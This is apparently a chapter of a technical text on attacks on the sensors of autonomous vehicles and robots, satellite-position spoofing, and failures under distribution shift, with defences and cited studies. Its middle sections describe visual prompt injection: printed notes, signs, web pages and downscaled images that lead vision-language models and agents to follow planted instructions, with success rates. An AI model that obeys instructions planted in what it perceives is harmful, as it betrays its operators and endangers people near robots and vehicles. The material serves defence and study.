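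The researchers also introduced three errors into recorded driving data. When they switched a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second, the tracking software discarded the car's history and could no longer predict its path. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg had the same weakness, though no attacker was involved. Delaying the lidar data by one second made a detector miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. Shifting the car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre made the software predict that another vehicle would accelerate towards it. The researchers altered the data directly, so the results show what such errors would do but not whether an attacker could cause them on a road.

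### Whether a second sensor stops an attack

An attacker who removes an object from the lidar data may achieve nothing if the camera still shows it. Sensor fusion is therefore one of the most common defences, but researchers have rarely tested attacks against it. Zhang and colleagues catalogued 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, only four of which had been tested on a system that combined sensors. The published success rates of the other 55 are weak evidence of how well those attacks would work on a car with cameras, lidar and radar, though they may be more relevant to a car with only cameras.

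Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, found the same gap when they reviewed 48 studies of attacks on road vehicles, chosen from 124 candidates. They counted 20 attack methods. In 41 studies, the attacker altered a sensor's raw input. Only seven studies covered attacks on systems that fuse sensors, and in some of those the attacker interfered with just one sensor. Fifteen studies included real-world tests, and none covered attacks that degrade perception gradually over a long time.

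Sixteen of the 48 proposed fusion as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack they had just demonstrated. Khan and colleagues blame the lack of testing on a widespread assumption that more sensors automatically mean more security. They also blame practical obstacles, since researchers who attack several sensors together need synchronised equipment, a closed test track and commercial software that few universities can get.

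Sensor fusion can fail if the software gives one sensor too much weight at the wrong moment, or if an attacker deceives several sensors consistently, for example with a single object whose shape fools both a camera and a lidar. Zhang and colleagues cite a successful attack of this kind.

Khan and colleagues simulated another coordinated attack by pasting a pedestrian into camera images and adding matching lidar points at the same place. They report that this can produce a confident detection of a person who isn't there. They edited recorded data and used no lasers, so the result is evidence about the fusion software, not about how easily someone could carry out the attack outdoors. Agreement between two sensors is therefore weak evidence when one attacker can control both.

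### Laboratory signs and cars on sale

Attacks on traffic signs have worked well in the laboratory for years. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested such attacks on four car models from brands that sell well in the United States. The attacks were printed patterns meant to make a camera system miss a stop sign or a speed limit. They had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

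Flaws in how Wang and colleagues reproduced the three attacks are an unlikely explanation. When they repeated the laboratory experiments, their versions worked 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, close to or above the published rates.

One likely reason is that the cars remember signs. Once the software has detected a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until the car has passed it. To hide the sign, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the software could detect it. If it succeeds with probability $p$ at each of $n$ independent moments, the probability of hiding the sign throughout is

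$$p^n$$

An attack that hides a sign in 90% of individual frames would hide it for 20 frames in a row only about 12% of the time if the outcomes were independent. The true figure could be higher because real frames resemble one another.

The same memory makes it easier to create a false sign, because a single detection is enough. That probability is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the software accepts a false sign in only 10% of frames, it has about an 88% chance of accepting it at least once in 20 frames. A designer who adds memory so that the software doesn't lose real signs therefore also needs a way to discard false ones.

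In some cases, an existing attack worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, so the 6.67% average doesn't mean that cars on sale are safe from these attacks. The experiments tested driver-assistance systems, and their results don't carry over to robotaxis with other sensors and detailed maps.

### Text that a model takes as an instruction

A vision-language model may follow instructions written on a note it sees on a table. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*, an attack that places instructions in material the model is supposed to examine. A note can't give a conventional sign detector a new task, because the detector only chooses from a fixed list of labels.

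Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, photographed a table with plastic fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets. They asked three models to plan how a robot arm should put a fruit in the blue basket. A printed note in the picture tried to change the plan, for example by claiming that a safety protocol ruled out the blue basket. With 20 different notes, three arrangements of the table and three ways of wording the task, the notes succeeded this often:

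| What the operator's command specified | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The basket | 19.2% | 21.3% | 5.2% |
| The fruit and the basket | 30.0% | 25.7% | 2.8% |
| The full sorting rule | 31.8% | 41.2% | 7.0% |
| Average | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

A note containing only "Have a nice day!" never produced a wrong plan of this kind, so text alone wasn't the cause. Surprisingly, all three models were most vulnerable when the operator had stated the full sorting rule. Perhaps a note that changes a rule looks more like a legitimate correction when the operator has already stated one.

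In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model mentioned the note in its explanation. It had read the text correctly and treated it as an order. When Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted, it usually rejected the note explicitly, while GPT-4o mostly did not mention it. The models only wrote plans from still pictures, and no robot carried them out. All three models are now old.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used a computer search to design signs that would steer drones and vehicles controlled by vision-language models. Their best success rates were 95.5% for a drone system that tracks objects, 81.8% for a driving model, 72.8% for a simulated drone landing and at least 87% for a real robotic vehicle. Simple signs often failed. When someone held up a sign reading "Proceed" at a crossing with pedestrians, the driving model correctly decided to stop, but it decided to go when the same word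 appeared in different colours.

Agents that operate a computer have the same weakness. *VPI-Bench* (2025) tested them with instructions displayed on web pages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried out the attacker's task in 31.7% of tests on Amazon pages and 16.7% on BBC pages, compared with 4.4% and 0% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A more capable model is evidently not always harder to mislead, possibly because it is also better at completing the attacker's task. Both models had much higher rates on email and messaging sites, often above 40%.

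### Why evidence and commands get mixed up

Burbano and colleagues describe the structure of a vision-language model with a formula:

$$y = f_l\big(f_v(I),\, f_t(p)\big)$$

Here the vision encoder $f_v$ converts the image $I$ into numbers, and $f_t$ does the same for the operator's prompt $p$. The language model $f_l$ combines these numbers to produce the answer $y$. Words in the picture and words in the prompt reach it in the same kind of representation, and the formula has no separate input that marks authority, so which words the model treats as orders depends on what it learned in training.

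A developer can train a model to give the operator's words priority, but can't simply train it to disregard all text in a scene, because a robot should obey a stop sign and keep away from a bench marked "wet paint". A note about a disabled basket could come from a supervisor who has just found a crack in it. The picture shows the note's text but usually not who put it there or whether that person had the right to change the task.

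Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences. Telling the model in its prompt to ignore instructions in the scene was 75–100% effective, depending on the model. Adding a second verification step was 85–100% effective, and covering all text before the model received the picture was 100% effective. None of these defences made the models worse at the sorting task, but that task didn't require reading. Covering all text wouldn't work for a robot that sorts medicines, because it has to read the labels.

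Another option is to enforce the most important rules outside the model. A controller that allows fruit only in the blue basket would block the wrong plan whichever note the model had read. It would also block a legitimate change until a person updated the rule.

### Pictures that change when software shrinks them

An instruction in an image can be hard to find at full size but readable after the input channel shrinks the image. Fine texture can obscure a large, faint pattern, and shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, which removes the texture and leaves the pattern. A person who checks the original may therefore approve it without noticing the instruction that reaches the model.

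Zeeshan and Satti (2025) reported in *Chameleon* that such images succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash 84.5% of the time when their program adjusted them in response to the model's answers, and 32.1% of the time when it did not.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, set a stricter test. They fixed 300 images in advance and showed them to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. An attack counted only if the model didn't report the hidden text at 512 × 512 pixels but did report it after shrinking:

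| Size after shrinking | Average success |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

The danger is much smaller at realistic image sizes. Even at GPT-6 Astra's "low" detail setting, a typical photograph arrives at about 512 × 384 pixels. The test also measured only whether a model could read the text, since the prompt asked what words it could see. When Zhao and colleagues gave the images to web agents, the agents did what the attacker wanted in only about 4% of runs.

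Ordinary changes to the input gave little protection. A program that compares what a model reads in an image at several sizes reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. Against images designed with this defence in mind, the rate fell from 42.5% to 15.0%. The program didn't reject any of the harmless images in the test, but it processes each image more than once, which takes extra time and money. A developer who can avoid shrinking the image removes the discrepancy between the original and what the model receives.

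### Ships at airports

The best-documented sensor attacks outside the laboratory target satellite positioning. *Jamming* drowns the satellites' signals in radio noise, so the receiver loses its position. *Spoofing* replaces them with imitations, so the receiver reports a false position and may appear to work normally. Both are possible because a satellite's signal is extremely weak when it reaches the ground. Received power falls with the square of the distance, so a transmitter a thousand times closer than the satellite needs only about a millionth of its power to produce an equally strong signal at the receiver.

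An attacker may jam a receiver first so that it is more likely to accept a false signal. In Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*, Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, explains that a jammed receiver loses the real satellites and starts searching for new signals. If an imitation signal is stronger than the noise, the receiver may lock onto it.

Shortly after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, navigation systems on ships in the region placed them at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land, and some tankers turned back. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) cites two counts. The shipping analysts Windward found that interference had disrupted more than 1,100 commercial ships on 28 February. Lloyd's List Intelligence, a maritime data company, recorded 1,735 incidents affecting 655 vessels by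 3 March, most lasting three to four hours. The two companies evidently counted differently, and neither total separates jamming from spoofing.

A false position can spread to other ships because vessels broadcast their GPS positions to one another to avoid collisions. Kassas, in *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals*, explains that spoofing therefore creates "ghost ships" on the screens of vessels whose own receivers may be working correctly. A tanker that appears 500 metres from its true position is more dangerous than one that appears to be at an airport, because a captain has no obvious reason to dismiss it.

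Faragher told a conference that interference also led to two groundings and one collision in 2025, at a combined cost of about $100 million. Interference also happens away from war zones. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes how seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach made radio calls late on 29 January 2026.

Spoofing also affects aircraft. Gaur, in *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*, reports estimates from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research that spoofing in civil aviation rose by 500% between January and August 2024. When the positioning system gives a wrong location, pilots have to rely on other instruments. An automated vehicle can do the same only if it has other instruments and a way to recognise that the satellite position is wrong.

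### Checking whether a reading is physically possible

A false signal often breaks a physical rule that a real object would obey. A solid car blocks laser light, so a lidar shouldn't receive echoes from the road directly behind it. If it does, the car may be fake. A real car also can't jump 20 metres sideways in a tenth of a second. Zhang and colleagues found that such checks work best outdoors, where a detailed scene has many relationships to test. The checks also raise some false alarms, because real objects such as wire fences and bushes let part of the light through.

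Satellite receivers can check for false signals by measuring the direction each signal comes from, since real satellites are spread across the sky and a single transmitter sends all its imitations from one direction. This takes several antennas and precise timing, which many vehicles don't have. A simpler check tests whether the distances to all the satellites are consistent with a single position, but an attacker can generate false distances that pass this test.

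Comparing satellite positions with readings from other sensors is a stronger check, but a simple comparison can miss slow drift. If the false position given to the Kalman filter described earlier moves away from the true one by half a metre every second, the difference between the filter's prediction and each reading settles at about 1.6 metres. This looks normal because the filter is set to allow for ordinary errors of around 7 metres. After a minute, the estimated position is wrong by nearly 30 metres.

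A monitor can add up these small differences. Averaged over 60 readings, the random error falls to about 0.9 metres, so a steady difference of 1.6 metres starts to look suspicious. With more precise sensors, a monitor can detect much smaller differences. Aldeen and colleagues cite one that can detect drifts of a few centimetres within about a minute.

### Comparing the satellite position with the view

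In 2026, Aldeen and colleagues trained a vision-language model to describe what a car was doing from its front camera, speed, acceleration and rate of turn. A program then checked whether the GNSS track implied the same manoeuvre. If the camera shows a right turn and the GNSS track shows a left turn, one of them is wrong.

To test this, they drove a car with recording equipment through Tuscaloosa, Alabama, and altered the recorded GNSS data. The model caught every false turn and every case where the GNSS track moved while the car stood still. It was right in 88–93% of cases where the GNSS position froze while the car kept moving. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were genuine, was 94–95%. Vision-language models without this training scored 23–32%.

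Running such a model continuously would take too much computing power for a car. Aldeen and colleagues therefore ran it only when the motion sensors suggested a new manoeuvre, which cut its use to 14% and brought the average computing time to 65–73 milliseconds per four-second stretch. An hour contains 900 stretches, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would give nine false alarms an hour. Since real spoofing is rare on most roads, that rate matters more in daily use than the F1 score.

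The method's design also means it cannot detect some attacks. If the false track drifts slowly into the next street while the car drives straight ahead, the camera and GNSS both indicate "driving straight". An attacker who also controls the camera images could keep the two consistent. The test also simulated the spoofing, so no false radio signals reached the receiver.

### What a signature proves

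If false signals have the same probability distribution as genuine ones, no program can tell them apart from the signals alone. A defender needs something the attacker can't imitate, such as a sensor the attacker can't reach or a secret the attacker doesn't have.

A *digital signature* uses such a secret. The sender computes a code from the message and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Changing even one bit of the message makes the check fail, and computing a new valid code without the private key is practically impossible. Aldeen and colleagues report that Europe's Galileo satellites already protect their signals cryptographically with a scheme called OSNMA, and that GPS has a protocol called CHIMERA. The receivers in most autonomous vehicles now in use are too old to process either one.

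A valid signature doesn't guarantee a correct position. An attacker can record a genuine satellite signal and rebroadcast it a moment later. The signature is still valid, but the receiver calculates its position from arrival times, so the delay can make that position wrong. A receiver with a good clock can reject signals with long delays, but not necessarily very short ones. Signatures don't prevent jamming either. If they work, the receiver rejects the imitations and reports that it has no position, which is much safer than reporting a wrong one if the vehicle has another way to navigate or can stop.

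Some cameras can sign their files in the same way, which would reveal whether someone had edited a picture after the camera signed it. But shrinking and compressing a picture also change the file, so the system has to check the signature before the input channel processes the picture. The model then receives an unsigned copy, and its developer has to protect the remaining steps by other means. Live video also needs a signed time, because yesterday's recording of an empty street would still carry a valid signature today. Anyone who extracts a camera's private key can use it to sign any file.

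A signature proves which device produced the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the scene was genuine. If someone places a large screen in front of a security camera and plays a video of an empty corridor, the camera will correctly sign every frame. To detect the trick, the system needs a different kind of reading, such as one from a lidar, which would measure a flat surface a metre away where the picture shows a long corridor.

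## When conditions differ from those in training

Accurate sensor readings can still mislead a system that learned to interpret them under different conditions. For example, a delivery robot's camera works as well on an icy morning as it did in summer, but if the robot was trained only on dry pavements, its estimate of how quickly it can stop may be badly wrong.

### What can change

The *joint distribution* of states and readings gives the probability of every combination of a state $x$ and a reading $y$. It has two factors:

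$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$$

$P(x)$ is how common state $x$ is, and $P(y\mid x)$ is how likely the sensor is to give reading $y$ in that state. *Distribution shift* means that the joint distribution $P(x,y)$ differs between training and use.

| What changes | Example | Part of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of states | Roadworks leave obstacles all over the pavement | $P(x)$ |
| Relation between reading and state | A red lamp means "unlocked" in the next warehouse | $P(y\mid x)$ |
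| Sensor | The robot gets a camera with a wider lens | $P(y\mid x)$, usually for every state |
| Kind of input | Someone leaves the town's first electric scooter on the pavement | Combinations that had a probability of zero in training |

A new sensor is strictly a case of a changed relation, but it is worth treating separately because engineers usually know when they have replaced a camera and can test the new one beforehand, whereas nobody tells them when the meaning of a lamp changes. Several changes often happen together, as when snow hides kerbs, dirties lenses and keeps cyclists at home.

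### The same alarm on another street

On the delivery robot's old street, where an obstacle was present in 1 of 1,000 checks, about 4.5% of its detector's alarms were genuine. Suppose the robot moves to a street with roadworks, where an obstacle is present in 1 of 10 checks. In 1,000 checks, the detector sounds for 95 of the 100 obstacles and for 18 of the 900 clear stretches, so the probability that an alarm is genuine is now

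$$\frac{95}{95+18} \approx 84\%$$

The detector works exactly as well as before, but when it gives no alarm, the probability of an obstacle is now about 1 in 180, compared with 1 in 20,000 on the old street.

A robot that keeps its old prior will go on treating an alarm as 4.5% likely to be genuine. Anyone who knows the new frequency can easily correct this. The prior odds have risen from 1:999 to 1:9, a factor of 111, so the old odds that an alarm is genuine should be multiplied by 111.

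The robot could also try to estimate the new frequency from its alarms, which now sound in 11.3% of checks instead of 2.1%. If the detector hasn't changed, that rise implies obstacles in 1 in 10 checks. But a dirty lens that raised the false-alarm rate from 2% to 11.2% would produce as many alarms on the old street, and fewer than 1% of them would be genuine. Someone has to check the pavement to find out which has happened.

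A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 made a familiar situation, the dark traffic signal, much more common for Waymo's cars. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and occasionally request confirmation first. This had worked in smaller outages. When nearly a third of the city lost power, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and their requests created a backlog. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion, and Waymo paused its service. By the company's account, the cars recognised the signals, but the confirmation procedure had been adequate only while dark signals were rare. Waymo is now sending its cars information about regional outages, in effect updating their estimate of how likely a dark signal is.

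### Several rules that fit the training data

Suppose every box in a robot's training pictures is brown. The rules "brown object on the pavement" and "box-shaped object on the pavement" then both classify every picture correctly. If 30% of the boxes in another city are white, the colour rule will miss them. More pictures of brown boxes wouldn't help, because both rules give the same answer for all of them. Engineers usually test a model on pictures set aside from the same collection, so the colour rule would pass the test too. The two reporters in the diamond vault example posed the same problem, since they agreed on every example that people could label.

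In *reinforcement learning* (RL), rewards shape an agent's behaviour. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that limited training data makes an RL agent's environment partially observable even when every sensor reading fully determines the state.

Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. A hand-drawn map unambiguously shows the right enclosure. The robot can also look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time. It learns to read every map of the training zoos perfectly, so there, following the map works better than looking. In new zoos it will misread some maps, and if it reads fewer than 95% of them correctly, looking would work better. Like a robot that sees the warehouse lamp without knowing the local convention, it has the information but can't reliably interpret it.

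To make this exact, let $D$ be the training data and $M$ a possible environment, meaning a complete set of rules for how the world responds to actions. Many environments fit $D$, each with a probability $P(M\mid D)$. If $J_M(\pi)$ is the average score of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$, the policy's expected score in use is

$$\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

provided the prior over environments was right. This is the score in a partially observable problem whose hidden state is the identity of $M$. The agent sees everything in front of it except which set of rules applies.

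In such a problem, an agent's best choice can be an action that isn't the best one in any single environment. Suppose one lever earns a point in environment A and loses two in environment B, a second lever does the reverse, and doing nothing earns zero. If the environments are equally likely, either lever loses half a point on average, so an agent that can't remember the outcome of its last pull should do nothing. An agent with a memory could pull one lever, see the result and then choose correctly.

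Memory matters just as much in their guessing game, where an agent has to name the item of clothing in a picture and loses a point for every wrong guess. Suppose the agent assigns a 60% probability to "T-shirt" and 40% to "coat". With memory, it can guess "T-shirt" and then "coat", losing 0.4 points on average. Without memory, it does best by guessing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.6 and 0.4, and loses about 0.98 points on average. A standard algorithm always guesses the most likely label, because that is the best policy on the training pictures. If that guess is wrong, it repeats it until the game ends.

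Ghosh and colleagues also trained a standard algorithm, PPO, on only 50 computer-generated mazes, each of which the agent sees in full from above. Its score on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it had started from. Ghosh (2021), in *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, explains that a trained agent that wrongly runs into a wall keeps making the same mistake, while a random agent sometimes gets out by chance.

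Their method, LEEP, trains four policies on different samples of the mazes, penalises them for diverging, and can still take any action that at least one favours. It avoided the decline. With 200 training levels per game, it clearly beat PPO in three of four games and matched it in the other. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, since LEEP's policies may simply have learned to read mazes better. The experiments also used small networks in simple games, so they are weak evidence about large models that keep a record of their failed attempts.

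### How much accuracy detectors lose

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on 12,424 street images taken in clear daylight, then tested them on images of fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset. They scored the detectors by mAP50, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects present and reports fewer that aren't there. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the real object's box closely enough.

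| Detector | Score in clear daylight | Loss in fog | Loss in rain | Loss in snow | Loss at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0.2% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

Fog probably does some harm, which the test may have missed because the fog scenes were easier. The fog images contain only about four cars each, while the clear test images contain about 11. Testing on clear-weather images from the second dataset would have separated the effect of the weather from the effect of changing datasets. The night average is weak in a different way, because it gives each class equal weight even though the night images contain 2,000 cars, 57 buses and 22 trucks. For YOLO11m, the loss at night was 22% for cars, 35% for people, 78%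 for buses and 91% for trucks.

The figures for people are more reliable because the night images contain 829 of them. YOLO11m found 55% of the people in clear daylight and 36% at night. When it did report a person, it was right about three quarters of the time in both conditions. Its calibration was slightly better at night, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.1 in daylight. But a person the model misses has no confidence score and isn't counted in that gap, so a detector can be well calibrated while missing most of the people in the road.

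Mahin and colleagues didn't train any detector on night images, so their results don't show how much of the loss is due to missing light and how much to unfamiliarity. If a copy of a detector were trained on night scenes and found the people the original had missed in the same images, those images must have contained enough information to detect them.

Changing the camera also lowers accuracy. Suppose a network trained with a camera 1.5 metres above the road judges distance by how far below the horizon an object's base appears. On a van with a camera at 2 metres, the network will place every object at three quarters of its true distance. In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025), Embacher, Holtz and colleagues found that current detectors lost significant accuracy when tested with a camera arrangement other than the one used in training. They recovered much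 of the loss by re-rendering the training images as the new cameras would have recorded them. *Plentiful CARLA Camera Rigs*, a benchmark introduced in *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026), renders identical simulated scenes for different camera arrangements, so only the cameras can cause a difference in results.

The effect of location is harder to isolate. *Understanding Cross-Sensor Feature Variations for Generalizable 3D Perception* (2026) describes driving datasets that differ in city, road layout, weather and sensors at once. If a model trained on one such dataset performs worse on another, the drop can't be attributed to the city alone.

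### Mammograms seven years apart

A model can keep its full ability to rank cases and still make many more wrong decisions. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, report such a case from Britain's National Health Service. They first ran Google's mammography system on the records of 115,973 women screened in 2015 and 2016. The system caught more cancers than the first human reader and would have recalled 6.5% of the women for further tests, compared with the reader's 5.5%.

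In 2023 they ran it on new patients at two screening services in London, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its threshold, the score above which it recommends a recall, on the 2016 data. After about two weeks they saw that it was recommending far too many recalls and raised the threshold:

| Share of women recalled | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
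| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Over the same period, the probability that the system scored a randomly chosen breast with cancer above one without cancer stayed at 0.98, so a hospital that checked only this measure would not have noticed the change. If every score rises by the same amount, more scores cross the threshold but the ranking stays the same.

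A changed sensor may partly explain this. In the older records, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer scanner and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one from the same manufacturer. If clinics used more of the newer scanners in 2023, recalls would have risen. The women screened may also have differed, and Kelly and colleagues note that the human readers' results shifted too. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, found that recalls fell by 20% in a Danish programme that used AI and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. It attributes such differences to the choice of threshold and how clinics settle disagreements, not to the algorithm.

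Recall rates are available immediately, but missed cancers take much longer to count. The two services found 73 cancers in the roughly six weeks of the study, or about 12 a week, and some missed cancers are found only at the next screening, three years later.

### Closed ramps and flooded roads

In June 2026, Waymo decided to recall the software of 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April when cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

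Distribution shift is a plausible explanation. Construction zones are rare and their layouts vary, and a measure introduced after the Phoenix events didn't prevent the ones in California. But the report leaves the field for the cause blank. It says that the cars failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Giving other hazards too much priority would be a planning fault, even in a car that had recognised the cones.

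An earlier recall shows that a car can recognise a hazard and still fail to respond safely. On 20 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an unoccupied Waymo car detected flood water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. That same day, Waymo stopped its cars from operating at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This remedy relies on the operator's use of weather information and maps instead of the car's perception, and it works only for conditions that somebody can foresee.

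### Recognising unfamiliar input

For conditions nobody foresaw, the system itself has to detect that an input is unlike its training data. The simplest method is to treat low confidence as a warning. This often works, but a classifier has to divide its confidence among the labels it was trained on, and an extreme input can raise its confidence in one of them instead of lowering it. Suppose a model tells cars from trucks by length, with even odds at 7 metres and 95% confidence in "truck" at 10 metres. A 30-metre tram is further from the 7-metre boundary than any truck, so the model labels it a truck with almost complete confidence.

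One kind of monitor compares the network's internal representation of an input with its representations of the training examples, and raises an alarm if even the nearest are far away. It would flag a tram much longer than anything in the training data. But if the network never learned to represent a feature, such as the meaning of a hand signal, the monitor cannot distinguish two scenes that differ only in that feature.

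A third method trains several models and checks whether they disagree. Models that have learned different rules from the brown boxes will disagree about a white one, but they may all have learned the colour rule and so agree. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tested this method in simulated driving and found extreme disagreement under harsh conditions. In one case, however, the models' confidence in a detection fell to similar, very low values, so a monitor that checked only for disagreement would not have raised an alert.

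None of these methods can detect a change in frequency from a single input. In San Francisco, for example, each dark signal looked like those in earlier outages.

### Sets of answers with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. For 90% coverage, it can work like this:

1. Collect 99 labelled examples that the model hasn't trained on.
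2. Score each by how little probability the model gave the correct label. If the model gave it 70%, the score is 0.3.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the limit. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new input, include every label whose score would be at most 0.8, meaning every label with a probability of at least 20%.

If the model considers a shape 70% likely to be a pedestrian, 25% a cyclist and 5% a post, the answer is the set "pedestrian or cyclist". The new example's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This guarantee holds however poor the model is, although a poor model will produce large sets.

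That step assumes *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the new example and the 99 old ones is equally likely. The assumption fails if the engineers collected their examples by day and the car drives at night. If 40% of night scores exceed 0.8, the sets contain the right answer only 60% of the time, and the output doesn't show this. In general, coverage can fall by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new distributions.

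A change in how often obstacles appear can break a conformal method's guarantee. When obstacles are present in 1 of 1,000 checks, "clear" is over 95% likely to be right even after the obstacle detector raises an alarm. A conformal method with a target of 99% would therefore answer "clear" every time and be right in 99.9% of checks. On the street with roadworks, the same answer is right in only 90% of checks. Engineers who know the new frequencies can restore the guarantee by reweighting the old examples.

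Even without any shift, the guarantee holds only on average. If a car does 1% of its driving at night, its sets could always be wrong at night and still be right 90% of the time overall, as long as they are right 91% of the time by day.

### When detection cannot be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked whether any algorithm can learn to recognise unfamiliar input from familiar examples alone. Learning here means that the algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable as it receives more examples, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are. They proved that no algorithm can do this in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Even without overlap, detection is learnable with standard fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, although a one-megapixel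 colour picture has $2^{24{,}000{,}000}$ possible versions.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result. They let the algorithm keep asking for examples, with no limit fixed in advance, and showed that it can still fail when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. If inputs are points on a map and the training examples are a hundred dots, the familiar region might be one large area containing all the dots, or a hundred tiny areas with unfamiliar inputs between them. Either could have produced the same dots, so no detector can be right about the gaps in both cases.

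Further assumptions rule out some of these possibilities:

| Extra assumption | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs are more than a known distance apart | Any input within that distance of a training example must be familiar |
| Inputs don't overlap, and the probability density of one kind is smooth to a known degree | Probability can't be concentrated in arbitrarily tiny islands |
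| Inputs don't overlap, and familiar ones are spread continuously over a region without dents or holes | Anything between familiar examples must be familiar |

Any of these assumptions makes detection learnable. The basic method accepts an input only if it would be familiar under every possibility that fits the training data. It never lets an unfamiliar input through, but at first it rejects many familiar ones. If engineers also know the maximum size of the familiar region, they can calculate in advance how many examples they need under the first two assumptions, but not under the third.

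The number of examples needed may be hopelessly large. Putting one example in every cell of a grid with ten steps per dimension takes 100 examples in two dimensions and ten billion in ten. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors of unfamiliar inputs work as well as they do because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties. Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere, though they find that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in content and style.

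### Whether more training data is the answer

Because unfamiliar input is so hard to recognise, developers could try to make it rarer by training on data so varied that little is new. The robot zookeeper, for example, would learn to read maps reliably if it trained in enough zoos. There is good evidence that varied training helps. In *OmniEarth* (2026), a test on satellite images, the general model InternVL3.5-38B scored 62.3% on a task with degraded pictures, while two models specialised in satellite images scored about 25% to 27%. The general model may also be better for other reasons, such as its size. Similarly, *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found that vision-language models often perform well despite severe noise and heavy compression, which are both common in pictures from the internet.

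Some of the best evidence on the other side comes from the same benchmark, where enlarging an image by resampling, or slightly distorting its geometry, lowered accuracy by up to 34 percentage points. Neither change would trouble a person much, and enlarging a picture needn't remove any information about the scene, so the models must have failed to use what they received. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP and related models, which learned from vast numbers of captioned web images, on difficult natural pictures and on pictures with misleading text. Versions of CLIP that developers had trained to be more robust were sometimes more vulnerable than the original.

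AI models have particular difficulty with combinations of image flaws. *SenseBench* (2026) tested 29 vision-language models on flawed satellite images. General models performed best on flaws found in ordinary photographs and specialised models on those found in satellite images, but performance collapsed when several flaws occurred together. Ten kinds of flaw at five strengths each make nearly ten million combinations, so a training set can include every flaw and still lack most of the combinations.

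Examples of rare events also take a lot of driving to collect. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver before one first passed a ramp-closure sign in Phoenix. A layout of cones that occurs once in 10 million miles would appear about ten times in that distance, and probably fewer, since only some of those miles were on freeways.

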